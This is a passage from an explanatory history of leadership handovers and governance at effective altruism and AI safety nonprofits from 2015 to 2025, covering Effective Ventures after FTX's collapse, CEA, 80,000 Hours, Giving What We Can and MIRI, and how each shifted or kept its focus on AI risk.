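# Leadership handovers at effective altruism and AI safety nonprofits, 2015–2025

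## Who appoints the leaders, and how the FTX collapse changed Effective Ventures

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. It developed around Oxford in the late 2000s and took its name in 2011. Its supporters choose which problems to fund or work on, called cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction.

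Between 2015 and 2025 most of the best-known nonprofits in EA and AI safety changed their chief executive at least once. Some also changed how much they worked on AI risk. A new leader may bring a new focus, but a board may equally well pick a leader to carry out a focus it has already settled on, and sometimes the two changes have nothing to do with each other. The organisations are:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA's main conferences and online forum and supports local groups.
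- 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that tackle what it sees as the world's most pressing problems.
- Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest groups working on AI risk.
- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of EA and AI safety work.
- Rethink Priorities does research for donors and charities across several cause areas.
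- The Alignment Research Center does theoretical research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University.
- Redwood Research does technical research on AI safety.

Effective Ventures (EV) legally housed the first three organizations for years. When it fell into crisis in late 2022, it drew leaders and senior staff away from CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, so this account of the handovers starts with EV.

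### Boards, sponsors and funders

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so final authority rests with its board, whose members are called trustees in UK charity law. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. When the post is vacant, the board often appoints an interim leader while a few trustees look for candidates, interview them and check references. The full board then votes. Trustees can delegate the daily running of a charity but remain responsible for it. In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), its report on Effective Ventures' UK charity, the Charity Commission for England and Wales reminds trustees that they must act only in the charity's interests, inform themselves before making decisions, and manage conflicts of interest.

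At some charities, the trustees also choose new trustees. The existing trustees of EV's UK charity select new ones by vote, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Donors, staff and the wider movement cannot vote to remove trustees.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that legally houses projects with no legal entity of their own. The sponsor legally owns the projects' money, and its board has the final say on who leads each project. Neither CEA nor 80,000 Hours had its own board, though many people in EA thought they were separate nonprofits. Project leaders did have some influence over who would supervise them, since EV gave them a window to object to the finalists when it recruited trustees after 2022.

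A dominant funder has no vote on who leads a charity but may matter as much as those who do. EV's UK charity gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, and its trustees list the loss of a major donor among the charity's key risks. In April 2022 the charity bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for educational events, with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. The board later decided to sell it because the project "did not meet the funding bar of our major funders". It sold for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

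Funders and boards can also share people. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* announced two new trustees of EV's US charity in the spring of 2023. A reader pointed out in the comments that all four board members now worked, or had once worked, for Open Philanthropy, and called this a "conflict of interest nightmare". According to the comments, Open Philanthropy's chief executive had also advised the committee that chose CEA's leader in 2019. Such ties make a board's independence hard to judge from its formal powers, though they don't mean that the funder instructs the board, and some overlap is bound to happen in a small field with one very large funder.

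### Two charities without a chief executive

Effective Ventures (EV) consists of two charities, called EV UK and EV US here. The founders set up EV UK in 2011 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and named it the Centre for Effective Altruism. For a while, the umbrella shared that name with one of its projects. By November 2022, EV housed three independent researchers and eleven projects, including Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a magazine and a grant-making fund.

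Neither charity had a chief executive. As Effective Ventures explained in January 2023, the project leaders reported directly to the boards. The boards had seven volunteer trustees between them: Will MacAskill, Tasha McCauley, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt in the UK, Rebecca Kagan and Nicole Ross in the US, and Nick Beckstead in both.

EV UK's income had grown too large for this arrangement. It rose from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the year after, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation*. The second figure overstates the increase because it includes EV US's income; the UK charity alone received £55.7 million. EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and its only in-house lawyer started that July.

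### What FTX's failure did to EV

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of EA and gave to its causes through the FTX Foundation. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

EV had ties to FTX through its trustees as well as its finances. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Both recused themselves from all board business related to FTX, so the UK board held its most urgent discussions without two of its five trustees, and the US board without one of its three. Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Because the projects were not separate legal entities, a claim over a donation to one project was a claim against the charity that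 housed them all.

EV UK reported the matter to the Charity Commission on 19 November. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and closed it in May 2024. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's funds after the collapse, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX money. But it also found that new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, and that the two men's double roles had left it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is fair but incomplete.

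The dispute over the money ended sooner. In December 2023 Robinson announced in *EV updates* (2023) that the two charities had together paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid about $4.2 million of that, so EV US paid some $22.5 million.

### Interim leaders, and a search that failed

At first the boards managed the crisis themselves. They soon decided that trustees should not be doing executives' work, and in mid-November 2022 EV UK made Howie Lempel its interim CEO. Lempel took leave from his job as chief executive of 80,000 Hours, one of EV's largest projects. In January 2023 EV US appointed Zach Robinson, until then chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. The boards described both jobs as temporary roles to handle the crisis and move the charities to a better structure.

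In the UK the succession went roughly to plan. Lempel's *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* (2023) introduced a successor who had spent eight years in consulting but was also an insider. Gledhill ran CEA's groups team and had helped pick the name "effective altruism" in 2011. Lempel expected to leave by about mid-November, and Gledhill became CEO on 1 January 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). Lempel went to Open Philanthropy instead of returning to 80,000 Hours, which then had to look for a permanent CEO.

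EV US began recruiting a new CEO to replace Robinson in 2023, and he planned to stay only until the end of January 2024. According to his *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (October 2024), the board went through a lengthy process but could not find anyone with both the operations experience and the knowledge of EA's peculiar trade-offs that the job needed. Robinson kept the post, passed many of its duties to Gledhill, and meanwhile became chief executive of CEA. He conceded that ideally different people would hold the two jobs, since a sponsor's interests can differ from its project's, notably over the terms on which the project leaves. Effective Ventures lists him on its website as CEO of EV US.

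### An entirely new set of trustees

Every trustee who sat on either board when FTX failed has since left. The UK dates below, except Cotton-Barratt's, come from *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* in the Companies House register.

| Trustee | Board | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | EV UK | Early 2023 | Allegations of sexual misconduct |
| Rebecca Kagan | EV US | April 2023 | Disagreement with the boards' strategy and approach |
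| Nick Beckstead | Both | 23 August 2023 | Ties to FTX kept him out of much board business |
| Will MacAskill | EV UK | 21 September 2023 | The same, with new trustees slow to arrive |
| Tasha McCauley | EV UK | 14 March 2024 | Had wanted to leave a year earlier, stayed for the crisis |
| Claire Zabel | EV UK | 28 March 2024 | As McCauley |
| Nicole Ross | EV US | During 2024 | As McCauley; kept her job at CEA |

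The boards hired a law firm to investigate Cotton-Barratt's case, and Robinson writes that the firm found evidence of misconduct. He dates the public allegations to early 2022, but he appears to mean 2023, because the trustees reported a historic safeguarding incident to the regulator in February 2023 and Cotton-Barratt was still on the board that January. Kagan later said she had disagreed with both EA's leaders and the board about their conduct before and after FTX's failure.

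Replacement trustees joined slowly. Robinson and Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the US board in April 2023, and Lincoln Quirk joined the UK board on 23 May. Anna Weldon, also of Open Philanthropy, became a US trustee in February 2024. Rose moved to the UK board on 9 February, when Johnstuart Winchell, who ran a charity that gives nonprofits free help with advertising, also joined. Winchell left less than six weeks later, though no reason is listed in the register, and Patrick Gruban joined the same day. Quirk, Rose and Gruban were still the only UK trustees when the charity prepared its accounts for the year to June 2025.

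One commenter on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* asked why a trustee who could not take part in so much of the work had stayed for nine months, and argued that finding new, trustworthy people should have been among the first problems to solve. MacAskill had meant to wait until replacements arrived but gave up waiting. Robinson offers some reasons why replacements were hard to find: the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, candidates could not see the legally privileged papers they needed to understand what they were taking on, and UK law makes it very difficult to pay trustees.

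After MacAskill left, EV UK had three trustees: McCauley, Zabel and Quirk. That November the board decided to break EV up. Two of the three had wanted to leave for months, and both were gone by the end of March. The delay therefore left most of the work of closing the charity to people who had not made the decision.

### Why EV broke up

Robinson attributes the problems mostly to scale. EV had built its governance for a small organisation and never rebuilt it for a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. Trustees gave it more hours than most charities get, but divided them among so many projects that none had enough supervision. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX failed but had carried out few of them. He says that appointing chief executives cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two.

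Robinson also thinks EA organisations undervalue professional experience and overvalue intelligence and "value alignment", meaning commitment to the movement's aims. This view is directly relevant to how boards pick leaders, and people who knew EV's troubles disputed it. One commenter had made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems, intending to show that outside experts helped, but found about as many cases where they had not. Another had tried the same exercise and got similarly mixed results. Robinson replied that he wanted expertise to count for more at the margin, not everywhere, which is a more modest claim than the one in his post's heading.

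The sharper disagreement was over how far to look into the past. EV had paid the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud, and EV published no further details. Kagan wanted an outside inquiry with public results, because she thought some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried. Robinson doubted that another inquiry would reveal much, because the people with unpublished information had little reason to share it, and an investigator who promised them confidentiality could not publish enough to restore trust. Robinson's prediction is reasonable, but it does not address Kagan's claim that leaders ignored warning signs.

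There was less to argue about in the break-up itself. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They also differed in how much legal and reputational risk they could bear, so any common policy left some of them unhappy, and a lawsuit against one threatened the rest. Independence would give each project a board with only one organisation to oversee. The trustees expected the spin-outs, in which projects moved into legal entities with their own boards, to take one to two years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, left on 1 February 2024 and the Centre for the Governance of AI on 15 November. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can have also left. CEA was still part of EV according to its report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). EV UK now expects to wind down "in 2026 or beyond", and Gledhill's title there has changed from CEO to director of operations.

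### Before, with or after

None of these changes at Effective Ventures came from a dispute about cause areas. EV UK's charitable objects, which name poverty, career choice and the effectiveness of charities, are the same in its 2023 and 2025 accounts. Lempel, Robinson and Gledhill came to repair the organisation and later worked to dismantle it. Whether cause areas played a part in the handovers at the projects is an open question. For each project, the test is whether its focus changed before, during or after the handover, and what reason the organisation gave. A change of focus means a documented shift in stated priorities, programmes, staff or spending toward or away from AI risk.

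Forethought, a small research group that EV UK housed, shows why the order of events matters, though it went through a spin-out rather than a handover. In the year to June 2023, it was promoting translations of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and doing some research on AI governance. By the time it left EV on 28 February 2025, it was already studying how to navigate a transition to superintelligent AI, so independence cannot have caused the change in focus.

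The inference is weaker for a new chief executive. One who was already a senior colleague may have caused a shift that came before the appointment, and the board may have chosen them because of it. A shift that came afterwards may have had an outside cause, most obviously the release of ChatGPT. That release came less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, so many of these organisations were looking for new leaders just as AI was becoming far more prominent. Stated reasons help identify the cause, but they are somewhat weaker evidence for the EV projects, because for months after the collapse their staff needed central approval for public statements about FTX, on the advice of lawyers who preferred silence.

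## New chief executives at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can

Among the projects EV housed, 80,000 Hours shifted decisively toward AI under a new chief executive. CEA's new leader chose to keep its focus broad, and Giving What We Can continued to focus on charitable giving. Nearly all the new leaders already worked for the organisation they took over or for EV.

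| Organisation | Leader | Took over | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | Will MacAskill | July 2016 | Trustee |
| CEA | Tara Mac Aulay | By October 2017 | Chief operating officer |
| CEA | Larissa Hesketh-Rowe | May 2018 | Chief operating officer |
| CEA | Max Dalton | January 2019 (interim), October 2019 | Head of content |
| CEA | Ben West | April 2023 (interim) | CEA staff |
| CEA | Zach Robinson | February 2024 | Chief executive of EV US |
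| 80,000 Hours | Howie Lempel | May 2022 | Chief of staff |
| 80,000 Hours | Brenton Mayer | Late 2022 (interim) | 80,000 Hours staff |
| 80,000 Hours | Niel Bowerman | Announced January 2024 | 80,000 Hours staff |
| Giving What We Can | Julia Wise | 2017 | CEA staff |
| Giving What We Can | Luke Freeman | July 2020 | Member who had taken the pledge |
| Giving What We Can | Sjir Hoeijmakers | September 2024 (interim), November 2024 | Director of research |

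### Four leaders of CEA in three years

Until 2016 CEA was a federation of five largely autonomous teams, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. That July MacAskill merged four of them under one management, left 80,000 Hours under its own management, and became chief executive. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) explained that the teams had been running overlapping projects and that joint decisions among their leaders were slow. He also had time to spare, because publicity for his book had died down and his university had reduced his teaching.

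MacAskill announced a greater focus on "cause neutrality", which means choosing causes by how much good one can do in them, instead of on global poverty. This is the clearest case at CEA of a new attitude to causes coinciding with a new chief executive. But MacAskill had been a founder and trustee for years, so he hardly needed the title to push for the change. He also did not present it as a move toward AI.

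Mac Aulay replaced MacAskill the next year, and he became president. MacAskill and Mac Aulay (2017), in *CEA update October 2017*, described this largely as a change of titles, since she had been setting CEA's strategy for months while he represented EA to academics, journalists and rich donors. Hesketh-Rowe had also run CEA in practice for several months before she got the title, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Larissa Hesketh-Rowe is the new CEO of CEA* (2018). Mac Aulay left for a new project that CEA called urgent and highly speculative but would not describe.

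Hesketh-Rowe was chief executive for less than a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019) that she had agreed to step down after long discussions with the trustees and managers. It praised her earlier work and called the chief executive's job "incredibly challenging", but gave no specific reason for her departure.

Dalton served as interim head while a committee of five looked for a successor. The committee asked more than 70 people for recommendations, investigated about a dozen candidates and chose Dalton, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, advised the committee and contributed to its final recommendation. The committee acknowledged that CEA had not consistently met its own standards in carrying out projects,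 and credited Dalton with improving this during his nine months as interim. The publicly stated concern in 2019 was competence, not which causes CEA favoured.

### The search of 2023

Dalton resigned early in 2023 and moved to an advisory role. He said he had loved building a team and its programmes, but FTX's failure had turned his job into dealing with the media, stakeholders and lawyers at long, unpredictable hours. He found this work very stressful and thought he was less good at it. He said his mental health had been bad for three months, and he feared that if he continued he would burn out with no handover. West took over in the interim. He thought CEA needed someone who could commit to at least four years, and said in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) that he could not.

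EV's boards gave the search to a committee of Dalton, EV UK trustee Claire Zabel, and Michelle Hutchinson, who had run Giving What We Can until the 2016 merger. When they launched the search, the three wrote that they were "both open to and enthusiastic about" candidates who wanted to change CEA significantly, perhaps even its name. A reader pointed out that CEA might choose a leader and a strategy in one step, and asked for a chance to comment before it committed to a new strategy. Dalton replied that the committee had discussed posting candidates' plans on the EA Forum, probably anonymously, but disagreed about whether this made sense.

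By the time of Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson's *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, people had nominated over 400 candidates. The search committee contacted more than 150 of them, about half of whom were already heavily involved in EA and a tenth hardly at all. It spoke to about 60, and over 25 applied. Around 20 applicants drafted a strategy for CEA. Some proposed fairly radical changes, while about half stayed closer to what CEA was doing. The committee judged the drafts more on reasoning and communication than on whether it agreed with the plans. It also called referees for about 15 applicants, earlier than usual, and then focused on fewer than five, leaving about ten others on hold. It kept the leading candidates' plans private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them wanted to shift CEA's focus toward AI.

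Readers asked why no professional recruiter was running the process. An adviser to the committee answered that outside experts had often been unhelpful or "actively harmful" in such decisions, because their usual clients wanted such different things. One of them replied that a good consultant should be able to learn a client's values, and that EA organisations would never get better at using outsiders if they never practised. The adviser partly agreed, but said that an organisation with an urgent post to fill would always put off practising.

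In December 2023 the boards announced that they had chosen Robinson. The US board formally made the decision; Robinson was a member but took no part. The UK board unanimously encouraged the choice. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023) mentions "dozens of blinded work tests", which assessors marked without knowing who had done them. "Dozens" presumably refers to tests rather than applicants, since only about 20 applicants had done the main one.

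Robinson was chief executive of EV US and one of the people who supervised CEA's leader, and a reader asked whether he had been the likely winner all along. A committee member, speaking personally, said he had been among the five to ten most promising people at the start. The member accepted that the committee had spent too much time on the process but was unsure how much shorter it should have been. A later commenter was much harsher, arguing that CEA had put applicants through screening, work trials and reference checks only to hire the most obvious insider, and so had got neither the speed of hiring someone it trusted nor the fresh thinking of an outsider.

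That goes too far. A place in the top ten out of 400 nominees is a strong start but doesn't guarantee the job, and the board would have faced a worse complaint if it had simply appointed its own colleague. The criticism of the burden on applicants is fair, though, and the committee member largely conceded it.

Robinson had come from Open Philanthropy, CEA's main funder. He also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors of the AI company Anthropic. One commenter, who welcomed the appointment overall, feared that his link to Open Philanthropy would make CEA less independent of its funder's views and make him harder to remove if he did badly. The commenter also worried that his seat on the trust might discourage people in EA from criticising Anthropic. The committee member's reply discussed the length of the search but did not address these concerns.

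### Principles first

In August 2024, Robinson committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, promoting EA's ways of reasoning ahead of any one cause area. He argued that people from different causes learn from one another and change their minds when they share a community, and gave himself as an example. When he joined Open Philanthropy, he thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. Years of conversation with colleagues who shared his values but not his priorities changed his mind. By 2024, he personally gave AI much more weight than any other existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

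CEA's chief executive had come to care a great deal about AI risk, and the committee that chose him would have accepted a change of direction, but he decided against one. His decision is good evidence that an organisation need not adopt its leader's own priorities. He conceded that there had been "a chance that CEA would make a pivot". Robinson and Howie (2026) later called the recommitment to CEA's existing direction the first major strategic decision of his tenure.

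The policy did not mean treating all causes equally. In 2023, before Robinson arrived, a third of the main-stage content at CEA's EA Global conferences covered subjects common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was on reducing existential risk (about 43% of the total), 21% on global health and development and 15% on animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving more attention than any other cause, though he worried that this could go too far. He relied partly on the views of experts and heavily involved members, and recognised that this could become circular if surveys of these people were used to justify inviting more people who agree with them. A reader added that the funder's preferences influence who applies to work at CEA, and therefore which experts its staff are inclined to trust.

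### Growth, and an argument about what it is for

Robinson spent 2024 recruiting and cutting costs by a quarter, and deliberately put off trying to expand EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship* set out a plan for 2025 and 2026 to take more responsibility for the whole movement. The top priority was growth, supported by a better public reputation for EA, a wider range of donors and a stronger CEA outside EV.

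Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that 20–25% more people took part in CEA's programmes in 2025 at each level of involvement, above the target of 7.5–10% and after two years of moderate decline. Like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%, according to Robinson and Howie, although the staff grew from 42 to 66, including 13 people who transferred from elsewhere in EV. CEA had planned to have seven people working on communications by the end of the year but had three, and its departure from EV was delayed until 2026.

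These figures measure participation in CEA's own programmes. Some of the increase came from running more of them, such as nine EA Summits instead of three. It is much harder to know how much good the additional participants will do, which was the main subject of the dispute that followed.

In May 2026, *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) criticised the plan on the basis of the plan's own stated principles. hbesceli had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and then, from 2025 until March 2026, at a grant-making fund that became part of CEA. The post argues that EA is a question, "How can I do the most good?", and not a fixed set of answers. If community builders are judged by whether newcomers take jobs in approved fields, they have an incentive to supply the answer. hbesceli had seen this while managing a grants programme from 2018 to 2021, when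 CEA judged local groups mainly by whether their members went on to get potentially important jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a financial interest in what people decided. hbesceli argues that anyone whose real aim is to recruit for AI safety should do so openly.

Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs some measure, however imperfect, of whether they are acting. Other readers thought the critique had too little evidence. It relied heavily on the author's acquaintances and a 2022 Twitter poll, whereas the 2024 EA survey found that overall satisfaction with the community had been stable. One of these readers acknowledged that people who had joined earlier were less satisfied, as hbesceli had suspected, and another noted that the survey came too early to show the effects of the growth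 plan.

The grants example is the most persuasive part because it describes an actual incentive and comes from the person who administered the grants. It dates from before Robinson's time, so pressure toward favoured careers existed under earlier leaders. A principles-first policy at the top does not remove that pressure if people lower down are still funded according to where members end up working.

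### 80,000 Hours before Bowerman

After leading 80,000 Hours for ten years, Benjamin Todd became its president in May 2022, and Lempel took over as chief executive. Todd had lost enthusiasm for parts of the daily management and asked the board to look into it, and the board recommended Lempel. In *Leadership change at 80,000 Hours*, Todd and Lempel told readers to expect a smooth transition, and Lempel expected no major change of strategy.

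Lempel had been in the job for about six months when he left to help EV. Mayer then ran 80,000 Hours for more than a year. When Lempel decided not to return, the organisation advertised for a permanent successor but said it would more likely than not choose someone already on its staff. The first duty listed was setting the strategy, including which audiences to reach and what to recommend to them.

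The selection committee consisted of Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. They considered three internal candidates and dozens of others, using work tests, staff surveys and the candidates' own accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. They chose Bowerman, and EV's two boards approved. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin wrote that he expected Bowerman to "shift its strategy to keep up with events in the world". He didn't say which events, but the committee evidently wanted a chief executive who would change something, and the change came fourteen months later.

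### The decision to concentrate on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new effort on helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three main reasons: AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier; few people were working on its risks; and there was still time to influence its development before laws and norms became fixed. He called the decision a bet and accepted that people who expected AGI later, or who preferred advice on many causes whatever their view of AI, might reasonably disagree.

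80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when Todd was in charge. The later decision changed how the organisation acted on that ranking. Bowerman explained in a comment soon afterwards that the extent of the change varied greatly between programmes.

| Programme | Before March 2025 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Headhunting | Already concentrated on AI | No change |
| One-to-one advice | Preferred people interested in the top-ranked problems, especially AI | Little change, but a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
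| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% |
| Job board | Listed jobs across many causes | Fewer jobs unrelated to AI, more of them selected automatically |
| Website | New articles on many problems | No new articles unless they bear on AI; old ones less prominent |

80,000 Hours' services for individuals had mostly shifted their focus to AI before Bowerman took over. He changed the public side, which newcomers see. The organisation kept its general career guide as their main starting point, and still counted subjects such as pandemics as relevant where AI makes them more dangerous.

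Some readers accepted the case for AI but objected to how 80,000 Hours acted on it. One urged it to set up a sister organisation for AGI and leave the original alone, since no newer project could soon match its thirteen years of trust and prominent website. This reader added that if AGI was five years away, the world also needed specialists in nuclear war and pandemics doing their best work, whether or not they believed the forecast. Another worried that 80,000 Hours' reputation would suffer if AI progress stalled. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* criticised the lack of transparency and consultation.

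A staff member answered that they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but first had to decide what to do with the people they already had and the existing site, which did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Bowerman told another critic that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. The organisation was also accused of declaring the search for the best cause finished. Koehler, also of 80,000 Hours, replied that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

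The replies explain why 80,000 Hours used its existing resources for AI. They are weaker on what newcomers with other interests should do in the meantime, and Bowerman could mostly refer them only to smaller advisers such as Probably Good. CEA accepted responsibility for filling part of this gap. Oscar Howie, Robinson's chief of staff, wrote that Bowerman and his colleagues were applying EA's principles, even if CEA would draw some different conclusions from them. He said he was sad to lose their help in looking after the wider movement, but excited to see what they would achieve.

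Within a year, two organisations under the same parent charity, with many of the same advisers, had responded to the same progress in AI in opposite ways. Both had new chief executives who thought AI extremely important, and the difference came more from the organisations' purposes than from their leaders' views. 80,000 Hours recommends particular problems to people, so its advice changes when its view of those problems changes, while CEA runs a community for people who disagree about them. Bowerman probably influenced the timing and extent of the change at 80,000 Hours, but he is unlikely to have been the sole cause, given the long-standing ranking, the staff's existing views and the committee's wish for a new strategy.

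Legal independence does not explain it either. 80,000 Hours announced in December 2023, before Bowerman's appointment, that it would leave EV, but it did not complete the move until May 2025, two months after the AGI decision. It now consists of a nonprofit company that runs the programmes and a charity that handles donations, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). According to 80,000 Hours, the company's first board members were Konstantin Sietzy of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy and Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV trustee.

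### Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can lost its separate leadership in the 2016 merger, when Hutchinson left to help set up a research institute at Oxford. Wise led it from 2017 alongside her other work at CEA, but came to think it deserved more time than she could spare. Giving What We Can (2020) introduced Freeman as a full replacement who would also make the organisation more independent of CEA again.

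Freeman roughly doubled the number of people who had pledged to give away 10% of their income. He left in October 2024 and explained why in *Stepping down from GWWC* (Freeman, 2024). His reserves were running low after bereavements, the birth of his first child and a hard eighteen months at work. He felt he had to either commit to another three to five years or hand over, and the completion of the spin-out from EV on 31 August gave him a natural point to leave. Hoeijmakers had already stood in during Freeman's parental leave. A search committee interviewed five finalists, and Giving What We Can announced that the boards had voted unanimously in November to appoint Hoeijmakers.

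AI played no visible part in any of this. Giving What We Can's supporters can donate to work on AI risk, as they can to malaria nets or animal welfare, but the organisation said when it left EV that its mission and its focus on effective giving were unchanged. In the comments on hbesceli's critique, a volunteer organiser complained instead that it was becoming a fundraising business and had stopped supporting local groups. A staff member replied that it had lacked the capacity to run the groups safely and was now hiring people to bring them back, and that its goal was a million people giving $3 billion to effective charities.

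## Handovers to a colleague at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities

MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities passed the top job to a close colleague without an open search, unlike CEA, which searched widely before choosing Robinson. In three of their four handovers, the outgoing leader stayed on in another role, so less power may have changed hands than the new titles suggest.

### MIRI from Muehlhauser to Soares

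Luke Muehlhauser became MIRI's executive director in 2011 at the board's request, although he was reluctant to give up his research post. In 2015 he left to do research at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He announced in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he and the rest of the board unanimously supported Nate Soares as his successor. He praised Soares, a MIRI researcher, for his technical ability, his strategic thinking and how quickly he had learned new skills over the previous year. Muehlhauser promised to remain a donor and close adviser.

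Soares took over at MIRI on 1 June 2015. Ten days later, answering questions on the EA Forum, he described MIRI's work as the study of technical problems in AI safety. When asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination, because an arms race would make it much harder to ensure that people built a safe AI. MIRI made both its own priority in 2023, the year he gave up the top job.

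### What kind of work MIRI did

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The account of later phases below follows MIRI (2024).

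| Period | Main work | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning | Muehlhauser from 2011 |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, the basic theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act | Muehlhauser, then Soares from June 2015 |
| 2017–2020 | New alignment research with much more engineering | Soares |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan and writing up its views | Soares |
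| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | Soares, then Bourgon |

When Soares took over MIRI in 2015, its research on agent foundations was already under way, and he kept it as the main work for about a year and a half.

MIRI did not publish most of the research it began in 2017. Soares cared most about the part that sought a new foundation for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small numerical corrections used to train today's models. MIRI hoped people would find it easier to understand how such a system reasoned. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame the theory, their execution of it or the difficulty of the subject. They had also been moving too slowly for how soon they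 thought AGI might arrive.

Some of the researchers left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI's annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. At the end of 2020, MIRI was considering only new research strategies, such as housing a wider variety of approaches or committing to a single new one. After two years of searching, it had found nothing that Soares and Yudkowsky had much hope in. So MIRI had lost faith in its main research well before it changed its chief executive, but it had not yet thought of replacing that research with policy work.

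### The handover to Bourgon

MIRI tried out Malo Bourgon in the top job from February 2023, made the change official in June and announced it in October. Bourgon had been chief operating officer and had worked there longer than anyone except Yudkowsky. Soares became president and stayed on the board. Yudkowsky became the board's chair, which MIRI said acknowledged how much weight his views already had.

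Bourgon's title is CEO because MIRI reserves "director" for board members, and he is not one. His predecessor sits on the board that supervises Bourgon, under a chair who co-founded the organisation. The three men also disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them his own research budget.

Soares called the handover "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had run MIRI from day to day for years while Soares concentrated on research and strategy. He also made the change because he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use the social and political possibilities that wider awareness of AI had opened up. Before that, morale had been low and he had seen few hopeful paths.

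A reader asked why anyone would want to preserve the status quo if morale was low. Bourgon replied that Soares had still been in charge, however much he delegated, and so had strongly influenced the culture. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their favourite research and showed their despair openly, which Bourgon thought had been hard on MIRI because they were its chief executive and founder. Bourgon believed he was better at managing people and hoped to raise morale.

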